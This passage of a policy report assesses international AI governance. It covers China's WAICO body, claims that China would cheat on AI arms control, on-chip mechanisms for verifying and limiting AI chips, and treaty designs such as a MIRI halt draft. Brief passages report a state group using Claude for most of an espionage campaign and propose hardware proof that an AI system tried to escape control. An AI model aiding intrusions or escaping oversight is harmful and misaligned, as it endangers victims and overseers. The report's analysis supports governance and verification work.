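Li also proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will be based. They included Russia, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). None was a G7 or EU country, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania were among those that signed two weeks later (Fudan University, 2026). By November there were 38 signatories and China had become the first to ratify, according to a foreign ministry spokesman cited by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026).

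Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reviews the agreement article by article. Members would match suppliers of AI with countries that need it, train people, coordinate standards and cooperate on open-source software. Article 2 also commits the organisation to joint work on AI's risks. But Article 3 limits its work to civilian AI, so it doesn't cover the PLA, just as European law exempts armies.

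The organisation will have a decision-making Council and a Secretariat. In Magliveras's account, members have to pay annual dues, but they don't have to test a model, delay one or admit an inspector. The Council decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two thirds of the members present and voting. If all 38 signatories joined, 26 would make a quorum and 18 votes could carry a decision, so the others could outvote China. China concedes little by accepting this, because the Council has no power over anything China wants to protect.

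Any state may apply to join the organization, the agreement sets no criteria for membership, and a member can leave with a year's notice. In the autumn of 2026 Beijing invited the European Commission to join, according to a Brussels report relayed by Zerkalo.az, an Azerbaijani news site. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the launch and said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries". Poorer countries have good reasons to want such a body, whatever China's motives are. China would gain influence over technical standards and a larger market for its models.

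### The case that China wants arms control in order to cheat

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg argue that China favours limits on AI for two reasons. They say China intends to break the limits, knowing that American courts and agencies will make American companies obey them. They also say China is behind in the most capable models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down. Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, the American think tank that published the article, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies.

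They support part of this with evidence. On trade, they cite a history of the decline of America's telecoms equipment industry. They also describe chips that reached China through intermediaries. Another example is a 2025 espionage campaign in which, according to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude for 80 to 90 percent of the work. The group attacked about thirty targets and broke into roughly four. Dodge and Hochberg also cite Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology, some of which ended up helping weapons programmes.

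These examples show that China spies and gets around other countries' controls, and that sharing technology can spread weapons, but not that China breaks arms control agreements it has signed. The countries that cheated in the article's historical section are Germany after the First World War and the Soviet Union, and the article gives no source for its two claims about what Beijing intends. The claim that China is behind is much better supported, but the fact that a country that is behind would benefit from slowing the leader is weak evidence that its fears are false.

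The plan they describe also differs from what China has proposed. They expect WAICO to impose "regulatory delay on the leader", but the United States isn't a member and the organisation can't bind it. Neither the 2023 initiative nor the 2025 plan would slow an American company. Their other fear, that WAICO will help spread technology to China and its allies, fits the agreement better, since sharing technology is one of WAICO's stated functions.

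Dodge and Hochberg say inspection can't work because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing email, with nothing for an inspector to see. That is a strong objection to rules about how states use AI, but a weaker one to limits on chips. They themselves want Washington to control chips sold abroad, including those "already in the wild". If American officials can track chips well enough to deny them to China, inspectors could probably count some of them.

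They recommend that the United States deny China AI capability as broadly as possible and create an "asymmetric advantage" for itself. A Chinese reader could cite that recommendation as a reason to refuse any American offer, just as they cite China's record as a reason to refuse any Chinese one.

### How China has treated its other commitments

China's record is mixed, and generally better where others can check it. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when it took effect in 1997 and has hosted hundreds of inspections, although the US State Department says it can't certify that China complies fully. In 2014 China lost a World Trade Organization case over its limits on rare-earth exports, and it removed the limits the following year.

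China helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. It signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996 but has never ratified it. It has announced no test since then, and denies American accusations that it has secretly carried out small ones. It refuses to negotiate limits on its growing arsenal, arguing that the American and Russian arsenals are far larger. In 2024 it suspended arms control talks with Washington over American arms sales to Taiwan.

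Two other cases would support Dodge and Hochberg's argument better than the ones they chose. In 2015 Presidents Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets. Intrusions seemed to fall for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. In 2016 China rejected a ruling on the South China Sea by an international tribunal formed under a convention China had ratified. The hacking agreement had no inspections, and the tribunal had no way to enforce its ruling. An AI agreement that relied on trust alone would have the same weaknesses, so the record is a good argument for demanding inspections rather than refusing to negotiate.

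### Who in China is afraid of AI?

Some Chinese scientists were worried about advanced AI by the late 2010s, well before such concern was useful in diplomacy. Singer, Elmgren and Guest drew on dozens of interviews for *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) and found people who "appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic AI risks". The best known is Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. He and the former diplomat Fu Ying belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which started in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes.

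The government's motives seem more mixed. Singer and colleagues think it backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions. They wrote in 2025 that the association represented China abroad but did not test models itself or impose rules on developers. Some of its member institutes do test for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make dangerous chemicals, but the quality of those tests is sometimes unclear.

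Experts' private conversations also suggest real concern. Tsinghua's security centre and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI since 2019. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, says experts on both sides have similar worries. Her colleague Sun Chenghao lists loss of control over AI and its use in making bioweapons among the dangers that neither country can handle alone. But Sun also calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems "unrealistic", so experts who share these worries don't necessarily support strict limits.

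In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published an article on losing control of AI. The journal's main readers are Party officials, so the article is harder to dismiss as a show for foreigners than a speech at an international conference. But a rule that made a leading Chinese laboratory delay a model would be much better evidence of how far the leadership shares these fears.

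China does have binding rules for AI at home. Companies have to register chatbots with the authorities and test them before offering them to the public, which is more than American federal law requires. But the tests largely concern political content and other forbidden speech. The rules show that Beijing is willing to burden its own companies, though mostly to control speech rather than to make AI safer.

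### A ban on weapons that hardly anyone wants

China supports a ban on some autonomous weapons, and the United States opposes it. How much the ban would restrict China depends on whether a weapon must have all five features listed in China's 2022 paper to count as "unacceptable".

Meeting just one of China's five criteria can hardly be enough to make a weapon unacceptable, since lethality alone would then ban rifles. If a weapon must meet all five, including being impossible to stop, then any weapon with an off switch is acceptable. The usual definition of autonomous weapons is much wider. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) describes them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without human intervention. That includes a drone that hunts tanks by itself but can be recalled, which China's definition would treat as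 acceptable.

A draft from the Geneva talks, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026), would require more than an off switch. States would have to make sure they can deactivate such weapons in time, and also confine them to a set area and to military targets. Even with an off switch, the tank-hunting drone would still have to stay within those limits.

China's proposal looks like a way to support a ban without giving up anything the PLA is likely to want. A weapon that kills indiscriminately is already illegal under the laws of war. When China first called for a ban, in 2018, it wanted to forbid only the use of fully autonomous weapons, leaving armies free to develop them. However, China's paper says its list is not exhaustive, so its diplomats could accept a wider ban later. They might also have started with the weapons that most states could agree to prohibit.

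China's position on nuclear weapons is harder to interpret. In September 2024 it declined to sign a summit text in Seoul that called for human control over them, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Two months later Xi agreed to the same principle with President Biden. He may have objected more to who wrote the Seoul text, or to the rest of it, than to human control.

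### Rare earths as China's chip controls

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which are used in the powerful magnets in electric cars, missiles and fighter aircraft. China refines about nine tenths of the world's supply. On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced high tariffs on most of the world, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of the metals, citing national security and non-proliferation.

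In October China extended its controls to five more metals and to goods made abroad. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. Officials would generally have refused licences for foreign military users, and would have judged requests connected with advanced chips, or with AI that had potential military uses, case by case.

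China's controls closely resemble the American chip controls, probably deliberately. Both governments claim power over foreign factories because of what those factories buy from them. Both cite military uses to justify controls that also hurt civilians. Carmakers in several countries had to pause production in 2025 because they couldn't get magnets. Both governments have also bargained with their controls. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, China suspended its October rules for a year and the United States delayed its Affiliates Rule.

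China's licences apply to exports to every country, while the American rules name the countries they restrict. This difference is in China's favour, but a licence system lets officials discriminate between countries without writing it down, and the timing suggests that the April rules were largely a reply to the tariffs. The military reason has some basis, because the United States puts rare-earth magnets into weapons that it sells to Taiwan. Trade and rivalry probably both drove these controls, which, like the chip controls, can't be a safety pretext.

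In the rare-earth case that China lost in 2014, it defended its earlier export quotas as a way to conserve a natural resource. The WTO panel found that the quotas were designed to serve industrial policy, which is closer to a finding of pretext than anything in the American shrimp dispute. China obeyed the ruling, but it justifies its newer controls on national security grounds, which trade judges find much harder to test.

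### Why support open models?

China's official texts encourage open-source AI, and Chinese companies have released many strong models that anyone can download. The safety argument for this is that outside researchers can examine an open model for hidden flaws, and no government can suddenly switch it off for foreigners, as Washington did with Fable 5. But users can also remove an open model's safeguards, and nobody can recall it if it turns out to be dangerous. A government that mainly feared misuse would want to test for dangerous abilities before each release and hold some models back.

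The commercial explanation fits better. Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, says companies embraced open models because of American chip controls. It claims that Chinese models handle more than 60 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models, and that developers across Africa widely use them. A company without enough chips to serve users worldwide can let customers run its model in their own data centres. Chinese companies also keep some models closed. Alibaba, for example, did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model in 2025.

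Open release also has real strategic benefits for China. Free models reduce what American companies can charge, which Dodge and Hochberg see as deliberate economic damage, and they get other countries used to Chinese technology. Yet open release is an odd way to gain a military lead, because foreign armies can download the same files. It is more likely to narrow America's lead than to create a Chinese one. If a Chinese company builds the world's best model by a clear margin and Beijing still lets it publish the weights, the commitment to wide access will look much more like a principle.

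### Results on the seven signs

The table uses the same standards as the American one, with confidence in brackets. China does well on least discrimination partly because it asks for so little, and a text that limits nobody can't discriminate. The ratings for open models cover both the government's support and the companies' releases.

| | 2023 initiative and 2025 action plan | WAICO | Autonomous-weapons proposal | 2025 rare-earth controls | Open models |
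|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-binding | Weak (high) | Weak (high) | Weak (medium) | Weak (high) | Partial (low) |
| Fit to the hazard | Partial (medium) | Weak (medium) | Weak (medium) | Partial (medium) | Weak (medium) |
| Checkable evidence | Weak (medium) | Unclear | Weak (medium) | Weak (medium) | Partial (medium) |
| Least discrimination | Strong (medium) | Strong (medium) | Strong (medium) | Partial (low) | Strong (medium) |
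| Consistency | Partial (low) | Unclear | Partial (low) | Weak (medium) | Partial (medium) |
| Terms of exit and entry | Not applicable | Strong (medium) | Unclear | Weak (medium) | Not applicable |
| Reciprocal inspection | Weak (high) | Weak (high) | Weak (medium) | Weak (high) | Partial (medium) |
| Most likely motive | Mixed: influence, development and some fear (medium) | Influence and development (medium) | Mixed (low) | Trade leverage and military rivalry (medium) | Mostly commercial (medium) |
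| Entrenchment of a Chinese military lead | None (high) | None yet (high) | Very small (medium) | Unclear, but could slow rivals' weapons production (low) | None (medium) |

Secrecy limits several of these judgements. The PLA may have strict internal rules for its AI or none at all, so the weak ratings for self-binding describe only what China has promised in public. The commerce ministry doesn't explain individual rare-earth licence decisions, so outsiders must judge their consistency from the complaints of companies that were refused. A leaked letter, questions in Congress and a lawsuit revealed some of what American officials were thinking. There is no comparable record from Beijing, so outsiders can't tell how many of the officials behind these proposals fear AI and how many want influence. They also can't confirm or rule out Dodge and Hochberg's claim that the leadership already plans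 to cheat, since a government with such a plan would hide it.

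## Who would control limits built into AI chips?

Neither the United States nor China lets the other inspect its data centres. An *on-chip mechanism*, a feature built into an AI chip that reports or limits where or how the chip is used, could replace some inspections. It could also give whoever controls it power over every country that uses the chips. How much power depends on what the mechanism does and who holds its cryptographic keys. These are secret numbers used to sign messages with signatures that others can check but can't forge.

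### Locations, licences and rules

The weakest mechanism reports a chip's location. The chip answers a signal from a landmark, a trusted computer in a known place, and signs the answer with its own key to prove its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, this method usually shows only which country a chip is in, though a nearby landmark could locate it much more precisely.

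In peacetime, the landmark's owner could use the locations to catch smugglers. In a crisis, a list of a rival's data centres might help to plan a cyberattack or an air strike, although satellites can already find the largest ones. The chip could reveal less by measuring the distance itself and reporting only that it is in a permitted country. If chips stop working when no landmark answers, the landmark's owner could shut down a rival's chips by ignoring them. Designing chips to accept answers from landmarks in several countries would reduce that danger.

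A renewable operating licence gives its issuer more power. A government or some other authority signs the licence, and the chip checks the signature and date itself. The licence can arrive by any route, so the data centre doesn't have to be online. The issuer can shut the chip down remotely by not renewing the licence, without sending a stop signal. A government could also require licences only for very large training runs.

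Suppose that State B's million chips, from the earlier example, need 90-day licences from State A, with renewals spread evenly over that period. If A stops renewing them during a dispute over an island, B loses the use of about 11,000 chips a day, which adds up to a third of its chips in a month and all of them in three months. B would have some time to negotiate or find other chips, but it might also decide to attack while it still had most of its computing power. Longer licences would give B more time, but *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that they would also let chips run longer under outdated rules.

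The most powerful mechanism enforces rules on what a chip may compute. In flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, an extra processor beside the AI chip, called the guarantee processor, would enforce these rules by checking the data and instructions going in and out. Both would sit in a sealed enclosure that detects tampering. The rules might block any training run above 10²⁶ operations unless the model had passed certain tests. Whoever held the signing keys could change the rules through updates, and chips might have to install an update every three months to keep working.

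A state that could sign updates on its own could disadvantage a rival more subtly than by switching off its chips. Aarne and Petrie warn that a rule could slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one country uses. The state behind the rule could present it as a safety measure.

The same hardware could also help states that are behind in AI. A leading state could let an ally run its best model privately on the ally's own chips and give up the power to withdraw it. The chips would still prevent anyone from copying the model or removing its safeguards. America's allies might find this attractive after losing Fable 5 overnight.

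### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20 chips it sold to Chinese companies. A back door is a hidden way for an outsider to get into a device or control it. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted tracking in exported chips. It also said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 had a back door.

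Nvidia denied the accusation. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips had no back doors, kill switches or spyware. He also argued against adding them, because hackers and hostile governments could use them too.

Outsiders couldn't settle the matter because much of the H20's design is secret. Petrie and Aarne had written in April 2025 that new firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip, might make existing AI chips depend on occasional authorisation from their manufacturer. That makes the Chinese fear technically plausible, but it is not evidence that Nvidia had done it. In August, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly placed trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The trackers were separate from the chips, but the report is unlikely to have reassured Chinese buyers.

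Raising the alarm also suited Beijing's push for Chinese chips, and in the following weeks officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. The government's motives were probably mixed. Its refusal to publish evidence counts against it, as Washington's does in the Fable 5 case.

### The Chip Security Act

The tracking proposal that the Chinese regulator had in mind was the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The approved version did not require companies to build location tracking or remote shutdown into their chips, and it let the commerce secretary waive some requirements that might harm American competitiveness.

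But a press release from another House committee described the bill as requiring location verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Both descriptions can be right, because the bill defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include software, hardware or regular visits to the customer's data centre. The Commerce Department would have a year to require one. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that a year is too long and that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point about notice is a good one.

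The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia never put this in writing and didn't respond to questions about it. Soon afterwards, it announced that foreign companies that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the chips' locations for US government audits. That makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible.

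In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland cites unnamed people who said congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

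The act would do little to bind the United States or allow reciprocal inspection, because it covers only exported chips and its reports would go only to American officials. Like the chip controls it supports, it isn't a safety pretext. It also wouldn't create an off switch, but a foreign buyer would have to trust that Washington would never require Nvidia to add one later.

### Hardware that a rival could check

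Aarne, Petrie and their colleagues want hardware that even a suspicious state could trust. They would publish the design and source code so that anyone could look for back doors. Subtle weaknesses can still be hard to find afterwards, and they mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, an American encryption standard. They therefore also suggest that rival states design the riskiest parts together and justify every choice. If rivals couldn't work together, each bloc could build its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed.

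A good design doesn't prevent someone from altering the chips in the factory, so representatives of each bloc would watch production, outsiders would test every guarantee processor, and inspectors would examine a random sample of finished devices in detail. If inspectors sampled one device in a thousand and someone had altered 1,000 of them, they would have about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of sampling at least one altered device. With 5,000 altered devices, the chance would be over 99 percent, though the inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration.

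The hardware could also prove compliance without revealing the training method. Each guarantee processor would sign a record of what its chip had contributed to a model, and the processors would combine the records. If three groups of chips contributed 3 × 10²⁵, 4 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the total would be 9 × 10²⁵, but a rival would learn only that the model had used fewer than 10²⁶.

Aarne and Petrie think that even a military data centre with no internet connection could release statements like this. An army could then accept a limit on training without letting foreign inspectors see its models. Aarne and Petrie also suggest using such statements to prove that an AI system had tried to escape control. Without proof, a rival might think a warning about the escape attempt was a trick to make it slow down.

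If chips only report, no state gains a new way to switch off another state's chips. Compliance then depends on how others would respond to a violation. In Aarne and Petrie's model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of two states, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If a race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, a state benefits from breaking the agreement first only if doing so gives it more than a 74 percent chance of winning, because 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9) is about 0.74. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56 percent.

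They expect agreements based on reports to be more stable than agreements based on enforced rules, because a state that catches its rival cheating can drop its own limits at once. Under enforced rules, its chips would remain restricted while the cheater pulled ahead. But if the reporting agreement collapsed, both sides could immediately race with all their chips. The model's values are assumptions, and a government that expected victory to bring permanent dominance might put a much higher value on winning.

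### Four signatures out of five

Petrie and Aarne propose that each update to the rules a chip enforces need signatures from a minimum number of parties. Each party has its own secret key, and the chip counts the valid signatures. Suppose A, B and three other states, C, D and E, hold one key each, and an update needs four signatures.

A can't change the rules alone, or even with two allies. In a crisis with B, A couldn't suddenly forbid B's largest training runs unless C, D and E all agreed. But B doesn't have a veto, so the other four could adopt a rule that hurts only B. B needs one reliable partner to block such a rule.

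| Signatures needed, out of five | Can A and two allies change the rules? | Can the other four impose a rule on B? | States needed to block a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Yes | Yes | Three |
| Four | No | Yes | Two |
| Five | No | No | One |

The protection against abuse also allows deadlock. Suppose tests show that a new training method is dangerous, and A, C and E want to ban it. B suspects the ban is aimed at its companies, and D's companies profit from the method. With only three signatures, the ban fails. Rules could therefore be only as strict as the second most risk-tolerant of the five states would accept.

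If the existing rules also expire every three months and need four signatures to continue, B and D could stop every chip in all five countries by refusing to sign. They could threaten to do so to win concessions on something else. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a smaller number, such as a majority, extend the existing rules. B and D could then still block the ban, but shutting down the chips would take refusals from three states.

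For operating licences, a high threshold has the opposite effect. If each licence for B's chips needs four signatures, any two states can shut the chips down by not signing. If one signature is enough, B can sign its own licences and nobody can restrain it. If two are needed, B needs only one other state to sign, so its chips stop only if all four others refuse. A state worried about its rivals would therefore want to require many signatures for new rules and few for licences.

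### How much of this exists

Several of the components these limits would need are already in use. Many processors run only firmware that their manufacturer has signed, and some AI chips can encrypt their work and prove which software they are running. Nvidia has software for locating chips. Standard cryptography can require several signatures, and open designs for security processors exist.

Researchers have built a prototype that tests a model without showing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, companies were also working on trustworthy records of how a model was trained. Other parts are still only proposals: a guarantee processor that can check a whole training run, an enclosure that could resist a determined state, factories watched by rival governments, and keys shared among those governments. Using this hardware to limit what military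 drones do is even more speculative.

Petrie and Aarne estimated that a project costing $10 million to $100 million could produce a working version, and that deployment might take two to four years if it could easily be added to existing machines. If manufacturers had to build it into their chips, they expected the new chips to take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, that would happen between late 2030 and late 2034. Governments that want limits sooner would have to rely on cruder checks, such as seals, cameras and visits.

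### What sharing the keys can't fix

Sharing the keys wouldn't limit chips that lack the mechanism. The Commerce Department approved the export of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional records cited in Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). Approvals don't show how many chips arrived, but China also has chips from earlier years, and the United States has far more. Aarne and Petrie propose counting existing chips from manufacturers' records, adding the mechanism to some and inspecting others. All of this needs the owners' cooperation. Older chips will gradually matter less for training frontier models, but armies could keep using them to run models.

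A country that makes its own chips can also leave the mechanism out. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). The article's author voted as a congressman for a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. He says foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts, and he expects the Chip Security Act to help Chinese chips in the same way. He is arguing against the bill, and Beijing's pressure on companies to buy Chinese chips probably explains some of Huawei's growth. Still, a mechanism that only Washington controls gives buyers another reason to switch. Shared control would weaken that reason, though a state could still leave the arrangement gradually by making unrestricted chips.

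For now, no country can make frontier chips by itself. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could keep it that way, so that none could leave an agreement quickly. But that would preserve the power of the few countries that host the essential companies. These include TSMC in Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them. The Match Act, which congressional leaders agreed to put in the same defence bill, would require companies like ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines they had already sold. Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, so refusing permission could eventually stop a factory. Even if B had enough allies to block every change to the rules on its chips, it could still be unable to replace them.

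## Which treaty designs reduce the risk, and does universal participation help?

Even if states shared the keys to AI chips, a treaty would still have to settle how much AI each state may build and what should happen to states that refuse to take part. Researchers have proposed a halt led by the United States and China, a certification scheme for civilian AI, and a coalition of leading states that controls chips and lets others join.

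### A halt run by two governments

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty with fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation which believes that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Their treaty would halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades. They call their numbers guesses and say the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

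The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². It limits further training of existing models to 10²³ operations. These limits are low enough that the ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The draft also bans research that would make training much more efficient or improve AI chips. Without that ban, better algorithms would soon make these limits ineffective, because the computing needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold a year.

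Under the treaty, owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared building open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and move them into such buildings. Sixteen H100s can reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so people with smaller clusters could do little that the treaty forbids.

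Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their plan. But the draft treaty would preserve part of that lead, because its research ban would also stop those who are behind. Whoever had the best models when the treaty took effect would keep them and could run as many copies as their chips allowed.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would act only by consensus and could admit other members. Each country could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the treaty. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve every monitored training run in writing, so a French laboratory would need American and Chinese permission, while France would have no such say over American or Chinese laboratories. The Council could amend the treaty for everyone. It would also have to agree to any short-notice inspection of a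 suspicious site, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory.

Scher and colleagues propose this arrangement because no halt can work without the two leaders and a small council can act quickly. But it closely resembles the superpower cooperation behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it would give two rivals control over everyone else's AI.

The draft covers armed forces and intelligence agencies, which the European rules exempt, but armed forces could keep using existing models in weapons. Sensitive sites could have more automated checks and fewer visits by foreign inspectors, though Scher and colleagues accept that other members might find this unfair.

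### Could the MIRI draft excuse an attack?

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. If one of those countries tried to build superintelligence anyway, Article XII would let any member take "Protective Actions" against it, including cyberattacks, chip seizures and air strikes on data centres. Members could also take these actions against a member that cheated or a country that had left the treaty. They should normally try sanctions and other pressure first, and an attacker would have to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop.

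The article forbids using these actions "as a pretext for territorial acquisition, regime change, resource extraction, or broader military objectives". That would be hard to enforce, because the attacker needs "credible evidence" but nobody else has to accept it before the attack. Under the definitions, unauthorised training above the limits also counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. A company with 1,000 H100s could pass 10²⁴ operations in about a month. A state could therefore bomb a fairly small foreign data centre without showing that anyone there wanted to build anything dangerous.

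The Executive Council would review each attack afterwards. If that review also required consensus, an attacker with a seat on the Council could block any finding against itself. Other members would have promised not to retaliate against "measured" actions. But a treaty can't take away the rights of a country that never joined, so a victim outside the treaty could still claim self-defence and fight back.

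Scher and colleagues answer that states will act against such a threat whatever a treaty says, and that written conditions make abuse less likely. They have a point, since proposals for deterrence by sabotage already assume that rivals would attack dangerous projects. But the draft would give an aggressor a legal argument that it lacks today. A safer version would require inspectors from several uninvolved countries to confirm the violation before anyone used force, and would forbid an attack while the accused state was letting them in. The invasion of Iraq suggests that a determined government might ignore the inspectors, but it would have to break the treaty openly to do so.

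### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. A country would pass if its own regulators enforced minimum safety standards for frontier AI. Certified countries could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries chips. Similarly, in aviation, a UN agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the American regulator can ban a country's airlines if that country falls short of the agency's standards.

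The organisation might also require countries to enforce these trade rules to stay certified. Normally each country hopes that others will bear the cost of punishing a violator, but under this requirement a country that was lenient with a violator would risk losing its own certificate.

The scheme leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues argued that companies were doing most of the advanced work. In 2022 American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, and the US government about $3 billion. They also thought that arms control would be slow and that civilian rules shouldn't wait for it. They wanted governments to pursue military limits in parallel, and expected civilian standards to influence armies that buy civilian technology.

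This makes the scheme much easier to agree on but does little about military advantage. A state with a powerful military AI programme would keep it, and could vote to cut a rival's civilian companies off from chips and customers. So many goods are now made with some use of AI that losing certification might amount to a trade embargo. However, the scheme doesn't authorise force, and its board would include countries with and without frontier AI.

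### A coalition that others can join

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that a new international agency had found to meet its safeguards. Members would also have to adopt those safeguards and track their own chips. They could reconsider a country's exclusion if it began to comply.

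Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognizes only countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, this agreement would let a country qualify by its conduct. However, members "can reassess" an applicant but wouldn't have to. The proposal also includes an American-led partnership of allies to develop frontier AI, so some of the same governments might be building the most advanced models and deciding who could buy the chips needed to compete. The admission process would be much harder to abuse if any country that passed the agency's inspection were admitted without a further vote.

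| | MIRI draft | Civilian certification | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Large training runs, some research, chips and chip factories | Civilian frontier AI, through national regulators | Sales of the best chips |
| Armed forces | Covered, with lighter checks | Exempt | Unclear |
| Who decides | The United States and China at first, each with a veto | A board with frontier and other states | Member states, helped by an international agency |
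| Countries outside | No chips, and possibly attack | Loss of markets and perhaps chips | No large purchases of the best chips |
| Whom it favours most | The United States and China | States with strong military AI | Chip-producing states and their allies |

### What universal participation can and can't fix

When every country belongs to a treaty, developers can't escape its rules by moving abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, a company somewhere else would probably catch up with both within a couple of years. A short pause could therefore work with two members, but a pause lasting decades would need almost every country to join.

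Wide membership also weakens the complaint that a treaty is a club for the powerful, if new members get a real say. The MIRI draft aims for worldwide membership, but more than 190 countries could join without getting a vote on the Council. Nearly every state belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its members have unequal duties. China's AI cooperation organisation is open to all states but limits none of them. Universal participation does well on terms of entry, one of the seven signs of a real safety measure, but it doesn't show whether the strongest state has given anything up.

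### How the Montreal Protocol brought in nearly everyone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as those once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It took effect in less than sixteen months because it needed only eleven ratifications, from countries that together used two thirds of the chemicals. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

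Trade limits made it expensive to stay out of the treaty. Members stopped trading the controlled chemicals with non-members, and later stopped importing some products that contained them from those countries. A country that followed the rules without joining could ask for an exemption, so the limits mainly penalized countries that didn't follow the rules.

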